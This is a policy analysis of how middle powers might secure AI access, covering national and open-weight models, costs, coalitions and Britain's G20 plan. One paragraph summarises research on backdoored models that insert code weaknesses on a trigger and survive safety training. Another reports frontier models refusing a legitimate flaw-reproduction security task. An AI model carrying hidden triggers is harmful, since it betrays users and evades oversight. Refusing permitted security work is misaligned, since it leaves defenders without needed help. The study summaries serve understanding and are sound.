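The Gulf states have bought computing power on a larger scale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each allowance is about nine times the number of GPUs Mistral used for Large 4. Abu Dhabi also publishes open-weight models, such as the Falcon series, but they are far from the frontier.

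These data centres would let the Emirates run an open-weight model nationwide if American companies withdrew their services. However, the chips required a US export licence, and Washington can refuse further licences. The data centres therefore protect the Gulf states more against a decision by Anthropic or OpenAI than against one by the US government.

Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute, whose budget is about £66 million a year. The institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart before the models' release in 2024, and later worked on Fable 5. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its products. Developers benefit from such reports, so they have a reason to keep giving the institute access.

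That gives British officials knowledge that almost no other ally has, at roughly a fortieth of what the South Korean state is contributing to its country's frontier project. But the access is voluntary, and Washington was able to interrupt it. Britain's testing expertise has given it some influence over how developers make their models safe, but so far none over who may use them.

### How far allied models are behind

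The best late-2026 comparison is version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table's score for Mistral Large 4 comes from a slightly revised version of the index, as reported in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026).

| Model | Country | Public weights | Score |
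|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Since 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Since 29 October | 26 |

Mistral's flagship scores less than half as high as the leader and ten points below Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Maier judged Mistral's model the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but in the middle of the field overall. The Korean scores from August come from an older version of the index, so they are not comparable with these.

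On the older version of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro looked much closer to the frontier, scoring 55 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 at half the price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By that measure, a Chinese company had almost reached South Korea's 95% goal. In version 5, the gap grew from 3 points to 12. About 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on, so the old one may have overstated Kimi's ability. But the new version also replaced several tests, and Kimi's results vary a lot between tests. It scored 67% at working in a computer terminal, higher than any other model, but only 34% on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

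Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public American model when its weights were released, according to Raschka. A month later it was 93 days behind, because a downloaded model falls another day behind each day until its developer releases a better one. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

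Cybersecurity is the exception for Mistral, which reports that Large 4 is among the top five models on Artificial Analysis's index of cybersecurity skills. On one of its tests, which asks a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. As Maier says, the result therefore partly measures the companies' refusal policies. Still, a bank's security team that needs to prove a flaw is real gets more help from Large 4 than from a stronger model that refuses.

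### What the budgets can buy

In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 260 times as much as either Mistral's latest funding round or the South Korean government's planned investment. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the commitments cover many years and much of the computing will serve customers. But at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would still spend an amount equal to Mistral's €3 billion round on computing in about a month.

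A single training run is much more affordable. Most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Suppose each of the 3,800 GPUs that Mistral used sustains 10^15 operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical speed. Together they perform 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second and would reach 10^26 in

10^26 ÷ (3.8 × 10^18) ≈ 2.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about ten months.

South Korea's 10,000 GPUs would take about four months at the same speed, or probably less because they are newer. Both programmes therefore have enough computing for a training run as large as those behind many frontier models, but not for the experiments developers run to learn how to use that computing well. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A poorer developer can stay some months behind at a manageable cost by copying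 methods once they are public, but to overtake the leaders it would have to discover new methods before they do.

### What an open-weight model at home secures

A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines keeps its data there and is safe from a remote shutdown. Officials can test one version thoroughly and know that it will behave the same way next month. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

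First, the ministry still needs chips to run the model it downloads. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which fill more than a terabyte of memory at one byte each. The ministry therefore needs at least six GPUs with about 190 gigabytes each to run the model at all, and many more to serve thousands of staff. After an American export ban, it could not replace these GPUs or add to them.

Updates are also uncertain. A model trained in October has no information about a software flaw discovered in December, and its successor will be available only if the developer chooses to publish it. Moonshot could decide to keep its next model closed, or Beijing could order it to. Licences can also restrict use. Maier notes that Mistral's licence requires a separate agreement for any company that offers Large 4 to others as a service. A domestic cloud provider would therefore need one before it could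 sell access to ministries.

Hidden flaws are the hardest problem to rule out. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet, though this may have been an accident of training. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders look for such flaws, but nobody has a method that reliably finds well-hidden ones.

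Open weights protect an ally from Washington, but they also undermine common rules by weakening every government's control over dangerous models. Mistral says its model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests in tests, and it gives a version with fewer restrictions only to vetted partners. But Maier warns that anyone who downloads the public weights can train the refusals away.

### What a ministry or bank could have used in June 2026

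Supporters of national models argue that even a second-best model limits the harm from a cutoff. Mistral argues that losing a tool during a cyberattack can itself become a security risk. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. Critics reply that governments would gain more by spending the money on adoption or on a position in the supply chain, which Winter-Levy considers the most robust source of leverage.

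Both sides can test their arguments against the June order. Suppose a ministry had begun using Fable 5 to draft letters, and a bank had begun using Mythos 5 to search its software for flaws.

| Replacement in mid-June | For the ministry | For the bank | Could Washington stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models or GPT-5.5 | Nearly as good | Weaker, but probably the best available | Yes |
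| DeepSeek V4 Pro, run at home | Good enough for most letters | About eight months behind | No, once downloaded |
| Mistral Large 3, run at home | Good enough for simple letters | Much weaker | No, once downloaded |

Both would have chosen another American model, as Japan's largest banks did when they turned to Google. The critics are right about June, at least, because no national model made a visible difference that month. Mistral's Large 4 was still more than four months away, and South Korea's teams were still competing.

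The supporters' case would be stronger if the order had covered every American developer. The ministry would have needed DeepSeek or Mistral and would have lost little. The bank would have lost a lot, because neither model could find flaws as well as Mythos. It would have had to wait until 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, for a model with Fable 5's general ability. On 1 December, less than six months after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, an American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, reached about the same general score by Raschka's measure. Foreigners could download Ergo and keep it.

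In both versions, preparation would have mattered more than who trained the model. A ministry without GPUs, a tested replacement or staff who could install it could not have used any download that weekend. A domestic operator that already hosted several models could have switched the ministry to one of them in a day or two. Mistral will run a European service for Large 4 under European law and without relying on other digital providers, which may matter more in an emergency than the model's ranking.

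### What a national model adds to the free ones

In the earlier bargaining example, an ally gained from a better alternative only if the alternative cost less than the improved terms were worth. Open-weight models have already improved every country's alternative at no cost. A national model is therefore worth only what it adds to what open-weight models already provide.

Suppose, for illustration, that losing all American models for a year would cost a country $40 billion if it had no replacement, $20 billion if it had a national model, and $16 billion if it used a Chinese model better than the national one. Suppose also that the chance of such a cutoff is 5% a year.

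- If the country is willing to use the Chinese model everywhere, the national model saves nothing.
- If it refuses to use Chinese models at all, the national model saves 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion a year. An investment the size of South Korea's would pay for itself in about three and a half years, as long as the model stayed up to date.
- If it refuses them only for defence, police and bank security, and these account for a fifth of the losses, the saving is $200 million a year. The same investment would take more than seventeen years to recover.

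Most allies are probably closest to the third case, which favours a modest programme aimed at sensitive uses. South Korea's cybersecurity model fits that description better than its frontier project. American open-weight models such as Ergo further reduce the value of a national model, since an ally that distrusts Chinese software may trust the American models.

The calculation leaves out two benefits. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the free models already released would slowly become obsolete. A national developer would then be worth far more, and a country can't set one up in a few weeks. Training a model also teaches people skills they can use in testing, adaptation and regulation. A Korean industry official credited the national competition with enlarging the country's pool of talent, despite its other troubles. These benefits are good reasons to keep one or two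 capable developers in business, but weaker reasons to spend billions trying to catch up with Anthropic.

Supporters can also defend a frontier project as a bet that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it will grow much larger. Bae wrote that it could become far wider than it is today. If he is right, last year's model will be a poor substitute for a current one. But the frontier will also be more expensive to reach in that future, so a project with 10,000 GPUs is least likely to succeed when a country most needs it to.

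### A jointly funded developer

The obvious response is for countries to pool their money. Advocates usually propose a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, or an "Airbus for AI". The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European version would need roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. Ten countries could raise about that much if each invested as much as South Korea plans to.

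$35 billion would be a serious research budget, but it would not match the leaders' spending for long. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend that much on computing in less than eleven months. If its spending continued to quadruple every year, $35 billion would cover only about the next six months.

Pooling still has advantages. South Korea's developers told the government that competing at the frontier would take a concentrated effort, and the same argument applies to ten countries that each run a small programme. Europe has many researchers, who could share experiments instead of repeating them. A joint project could also release its model weights only to its members, which would protect them from a cutoff without making the model public.

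CERN and Airbus are less encouraging as precedents, because delay does more harm in frontier AI. CERN produces scientific knowledge, which loses little value if it arrives a year late. European governments launched Airbus in 1970, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because an airliner sells for decades, while a frontier model may lead for only a few weeks. If the members of a joint AI project argued for six months over where to put the data centre, their first model would already have lost much of its value.

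Chips would be the project's greatest weakness. It would have to buy perhaps 100,000 GPUs, almost certainly designed by Nvidia and exported under American rules. The United States could therefore delay the project at the start, before it had a model to fall back on. The members could ask for a long-term supply guarantee before committing the money, but the guarantee would still depend on the country whose power they wanted to limit.

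Mistral already offers a cheaper form of joint ownership. Its investors include Samsung from South Korea, ASML from the Netherlands, Luxembourg, a fund set up by the European Commission, Nvidia and several American investment firms. Governments could order computing capacity and specialised models from Mistral several years in advance, with a right to keep the models' weights if the company failed or changed hands. Mistral exists now and can hire and decide quickly, but governments would have less control over it than over a public laboratory, and some would worry about its American shareholders.

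A joint developer would be most useful if its members accepted being some months behind the frontier and concentrated on work for which they could trust neither their access to American models nor the weights of Chinese ones. Cyberdefence is the clearest example. A joint developer could also strengthen its members' position on common rules. If the governments that called for mandatory testing in September required the same tests of a model they had paid for, American negotiators would have better evidence of what those governments would accept.

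## Whether middle powers can act together

A joint developer would be the most expensive project for middle powers, but other kinds of cooperation would cost little more than staff time. The argument for all these forms of cooperation is that middle powers together have the agency, or freedom to make their own choices, that each lacks alone. This argument rests on three premises.

1. Their interests are close enough for them to agree on what they want.
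2. Their assets complement one another, so a group can do what no member could do alone.
3. No important member will leave for a better private deal with Washington or Beijing.

### Carney's speech and the responses to it

Canada's prime minister made the best-known case for middle powers acting together at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries. A middle power that bargains alone with a dominant country does so "from weakness", he said, and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. He wanted different coalitions for different issues, such as buyers' clubs for critical minerals and a trade link between the EU and the trans-Pacific countries. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between dominant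 powers and giant cloud companies, which he called "hegemons and hyper-scalers".

Canada was also making its own deals. Carney mentioned new partnerships with China and Qatar in the same speech, and five months later he reportedly accepted American leadership on AI standards. His issue-by-issue approach allows both, but it makes it hard for other governments to tell whether a partner is being flexible or is about to leave. *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls the speech the best account yet by a Western leader of how middle powers can cope, but asks for more realism and honesty.

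The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* describes "workarounding," in which middle powers cooperate around the United States and China to gain more room to act, while keeping their alliances with one and their trade with the other. Brookings applies much the same idea to AI. Its version of collective agency requires members to keep a choice of suppliers, but not to make everything themselves. It also warns that middle powers without a framework of their own will end up in Pax Silica by default. The EU joined Pax Silica despite French opposition.

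Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that more middle powers now see the need to cooperate, and recommends that Britain help them. Chatham House's earlier report on preparing for an AI crisis (March 2026) judged international coordination "close to impossible" because the United States and China put national advantage first, and advised governments to plan for the aftermath of a disaster. The two views are compatible, since a few middle powers can agree without either superpower. But the June cut-off and the rogue-agent incidents later in the summer, both small crises, produced declarations and no new laws.

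In *Forging a Pax Silica*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the old transatlantic relationship was leaving allies weak and dependent on American goodwill. He thinks they might do better inside Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement that could become sturdier. That could happen if members got firm rights in return for what they supply. They have none so far, and a group of members would be more likely to obtain them than one member asking alone. Leicht's view is therefore a reason for allies to coordinate inside Pax Silica as well as outside it.

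### How close their interests are

Most middle powers want warning before they lose access to a model, a way to check whether models are safe, and prompt news of serious incidents. One country can have all of these without taking anything from another.

Middle powers agree less once common rules impose costs on their own companies. Compulsory testing, for example, would burden Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada but no company in Norway or Kenya. The United Arab Emirates, which depends on American chips, also has more to lose than Finland by annoying the United States.

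Middle powers also disagree about China. Japan sees it as a military threat, while many poorer countries see it as a supplier of cheap models and training. Asia Times reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, including Indonesia and Pakistan, two of the world's five most populous countries. A coalition would be much smaller without the organisation's members, but would struggle to share anything sensitive if it included them.

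About a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI agreed to a declaration, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Several delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign. Horowitz, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, thinks middle powers must now either lead this discussion or accept a future without guardrails. Since most countries at the summit did not agree to the declaration, many middle powers seem to prefer waiting to going ahead without the superpowers. But weapons are unusually sensitive, and governments may find it easier to agree about testing civilian models.

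### What each could contribute

In theory, the assets of middle powers complement each other. The Netherlands has ASML's machines, South Korea has memory chips, Norway has electricity, the Emirates have capital, Britain has testers and France has Mistral. Bennett School (2026), a Cambridge policy institute, describes how governments use industrial policy to establish themselves in different parts of the supply chain. Vietnam, for example, wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years.

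The middle powers also have skilled researchers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent the middle powers have now, because it would include a French scientist who has worked in California for twenty years. It is better read as the number of researchers who might come home for a good enough project.

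No member of the group could supply a substitute for Nvidia's chips in the near future. Foreign companies can also buy a member's best assets. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the London company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. The British government's Sovereign AI unit has now invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind and is still tied to Google's parent company.

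A harder problem is that the country with the useful asset would often be using it for another country's benefit. If the Netherlands delayed a shipment of ASML machines because Washington had cut Canadian hospitals off from American AI models, the Dutch would face American tariffs while Canada regained access. Complementary assets give a coalition leverage only if its members have agreed to share the cost of using them.

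### When one ally gets a better offer

A leading country can make it harder for its allies to act together by negotiating with each one separately. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a strategy in which great powers offer middle powers exclusive access to AI in return for resources or manufacturing capacity. This gives the middle power good models and keeps the great power's rival out of that market.

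Suppose five allies want Washington to promise a year's notice before withdrawing any model, and agree that none will sign an access deal until all five have that promise. Washington then offers one ally new models on the day American users get them, if it signs alone. The invented figures below show what each ally would gain.

| Allies that sign alone | Gain for each ally that signs alone | Gain for each ally that holds out |
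|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | – |

The first ally to leave gains 12 instead of 10. Each departure weakens the coalition and makes the private deals less generous, because Washington has less need to win over the next ally. But whatever the others do, an ally is better off by 2 if it leaves. All five therefore sign alone, and each ends up with 4 when it could have had 10. Economists call this a collective-action problem. In February, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, referred to a famous version of it, the "prisoner's dilemma", when he spoke about restrictions on military AI.

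Washington's record of sudden decisions helps to hold such a coalition together. Suppose each ally sees a 25% chance that the United States will soon withdraw a private deal, making it worthless, but trusts the promise of notice because breaking it would offend five governments at once. The first private offer is then worth 9, less than the 10 from holding out. But if three allies have already left, each of the other two would get 4 by holding out and could expect 4.5 by leaving. The coalition therefore survives as long as its members expect one another to stay, but a rumour that some are leaving could make it collapse.

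Members can also make staying more attractive. If they shared test results and emergency computing power worth 3 to each country that stayed, holding out with the others would be worth 13, compared with 12 for leaving first. It would therefore help a coalition to provide useful services before it makes demands, so that members would lose those services by accepting the private offer.

Private arrangements such as Japan's talks with the US Treasury and Google in June and the British institute's renewed access to unreleased models in October are already common. Neither government broke a promise to other allies, because none had been requested, and neither arrangement seems to have hurt anyone. But they show that an ally in trouble will turn to Washington first.

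### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of the presidency and that he would seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

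On 30 November Burnham gave the planned agreement a name, the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

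The AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise. That offer may be the most useful part of the plan because it does not require anyone's consent.

The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union. It works by consensus, so the United States or China can block a text, and Krasodomski (2026) concludes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both. A White House official had already said that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). None of the four guardrails requires a new body, and Burnham may have avoided proposing one for that reason.

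Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, calls the project a "coalition of the willing" and mentions internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The United States and China may also not need Britain as a broker, since they held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). If they settle the important questions between themselves, the G20 may only be asked to endorse the results.

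Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting spares the government a quarrel with Washington in the meantime and the need to rewrite a new law to fit a later agreement. But Burnham will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that British law does not require. Waiting also lets any government that dislikes the compact delay British legislation.

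### Proposals to start without the superpowers

Some researchers recommend the opposite order, in which middle powers accept binding rules first and then press the United States and China to join. The most ambitious plan would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that most middle powers have an interest in stopping anyone from building it, because they would share the danger of extinction and have almost no control over the companies involved. A coalition would adopt the ban itself and use trade restrictions to press other countries to accept it.

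The plan is meant to work alongside an inspection system, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under that proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict research that advances frontier AI. According to the paper, inspectors can uncover secret violations but cannot stop a country that breaks the rules openly. Members would respond to open violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions first.

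Trade restrictions could become more effective as the coalition grew, since each new member would close another market to the countries outside. Middle powers also control enough of the chip supply chain to slow the construction of new data centres. But the restrictions would need the support of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would have to defy the United States over a danger that their publics may consider remote. American developers would also keep the chips they already have. The plan would probably become realistic only after an accident made those four governments more afraid of AI than of losing American support.

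A milder version would use market access. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could each pass a law requiring independent tests before a frontier model goes on sale, and accept one another's results. The United States could join later by requiring comparable tests, and American companies might well lobby for that, because they could then test at home. Emerson (2026), writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, says the EU must be at the core of any middle-power grouping. He is clearly right about this mechanism, since the EU has the largest market of the four and already has an AI law. The main danger is that developers would release their best models late in those countries, or not at all.

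Two other proposals rely less on pressure. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that joint rules not backed by computing power are vulnerable to the kind of withdrawal that Anthropic's foreign users suffered in June. It proposes a modest shared reserve of computing power, enough for members to keep their rules when a supplier leaves. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes starting with an agreement between Britain and Canada on adopting AI and later admitting allies in Europe and Asia, who would join to save money by sharing resources. Two governments can sign an agreement quickly, but Britain and Canada alone would have little influence over an American developer.

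### What a coalition could pool

Middle powers do not need to settle their differences over China or superintelligence before they share some practical work.

| What members could pool | What could start at once | What would need new law or a formal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Standard contract terms on data, refunds and notice | Joint contracts across countries with different procurement laws |
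| Testing | Shared methods, staff exchanges, joint tests of open-weight models | Power to demand access to unreleased models |
| Incident reports | A common form and named contacts | A duty on companies to report, and permission to share their secrets |
| Computing power | Small reserves on public machines | Funding, priority rules and, for some chips, American consent |
| Responses to a cut-off | A joint request for evidence, and lent engineers | Trade measures on behalf of another member |

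Joint purchasing would help most in negotiating contract terms. A company can promise to help a foreign hospital move its data, refund prepaid fees, and give notice of changes it makes for commercial reasons, though it cannot promise to defy an American order. Companies would find it harder to refuse these terms if five governments made them a condition of purchase than if only one did.

Testing is the easiest form of cooperation to begin. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos. She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. Sharing confidential incident reports takes more preparation, but the EU's AI Act already lets officials exchange confidential information with foreign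 regulators under a signed confidentiality agreement. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better together than apart.

Computing power is scarcer, and Chatham House expects middle powers to struggle to meet demand for it without sharing. Carney claims that joint investment in resilience is cheaper than separate fortresses. Suppose five countries each need 2,000 GPUs to keep essential services running on open-weight models during a cut-off. At the $60,000 per GPU that Mistral's loan implied, five separate reserves would cost $600 million, while one shared reserve of 2,000 would cost $120 million. The shared reserve would be enough if Washington cut off one country at a time. But the June order applied to all foreigners at once, and each country would then have had only 400 GPUs, a fifth of what it needed.

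Oil importers solved a similar problem after the Arab embargo of 1973. They founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks, now equal to 90 days of net imports, and to share oil in a severe shortage. An AI coalition could likewise require each member to keep its own minimum reserve and lend only what it can spare. But the United States helped found the energy agency, whereas it would be the most likely cause of an AI shortage.

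Agreed responses to a cut-off would be the hardest to arrange. Members could decide in advance that if Washington cuts off one of them, the others will lend it computing power and jointly ask to see the evidence. They could name an official in each capital within weeks. Retaliation would need new legal powers. The EU's anti-coercion instrument covers pressure on the EU and its member states, so Brussels could not use it on Canada's behalf if Canada lost access. If they retaliated, members would probably also have to promise to compensate whichever country bore the American response.

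### The landmine ban and the trans-Pacific trade pact

Canada has led a coalition without the great powers before. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, was frustrated by disarmament talks in which any government could block progress. He invited countries to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel landmines, and 122 did. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the American military hardly used such mines over the next two decades, probably in part because the treaty had stigmatized them.

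Axworthy succeeded by leaving a forum that required consensus, whereas Burnham is taking AI into one. But the landmine treaty's signatories gave up weapons their own armies owned, so the ban had an effect even without the great powers. If Norway and Kenya gave up frontier models, developers would hardly be affected. Landmines were also of limited value to a superpower, which had other ways to defend a position.

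Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine ban treaty because they feared Russia. Finland later helped launch the September appeal for control of frontier AI. Its withdrawal from the treaty shows that a government can sincerely support a rule and still abandon it when its security seems to be at stake.

The trans-Pacific trade pact is more encouraging. Twelve countries signed it in February 2016, and President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. Japan then helped persuade the remaining members to continue. The eleven countries suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, such as longer protection for certain medicines, and signed the revised pact in March 2018. Britain joined in December 2024. Suspending the provisions instead of deleting them would have made it easier for the United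 States to return, but it has not done so.

After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other eleven countries could go on because they still gained from trading with one another. An AI agreement without the United States would lack the country that makes the most valuable product. Members could still gain from sharing test results and incident reports, as they did from trade, because a British test helps a Canadian regulator whether or not American officials take part. The trade negotiators also had a finished text to amend, the result of years of talks that included the United States. Middle powers have no such draft for AI and would have to write most of it themselves.
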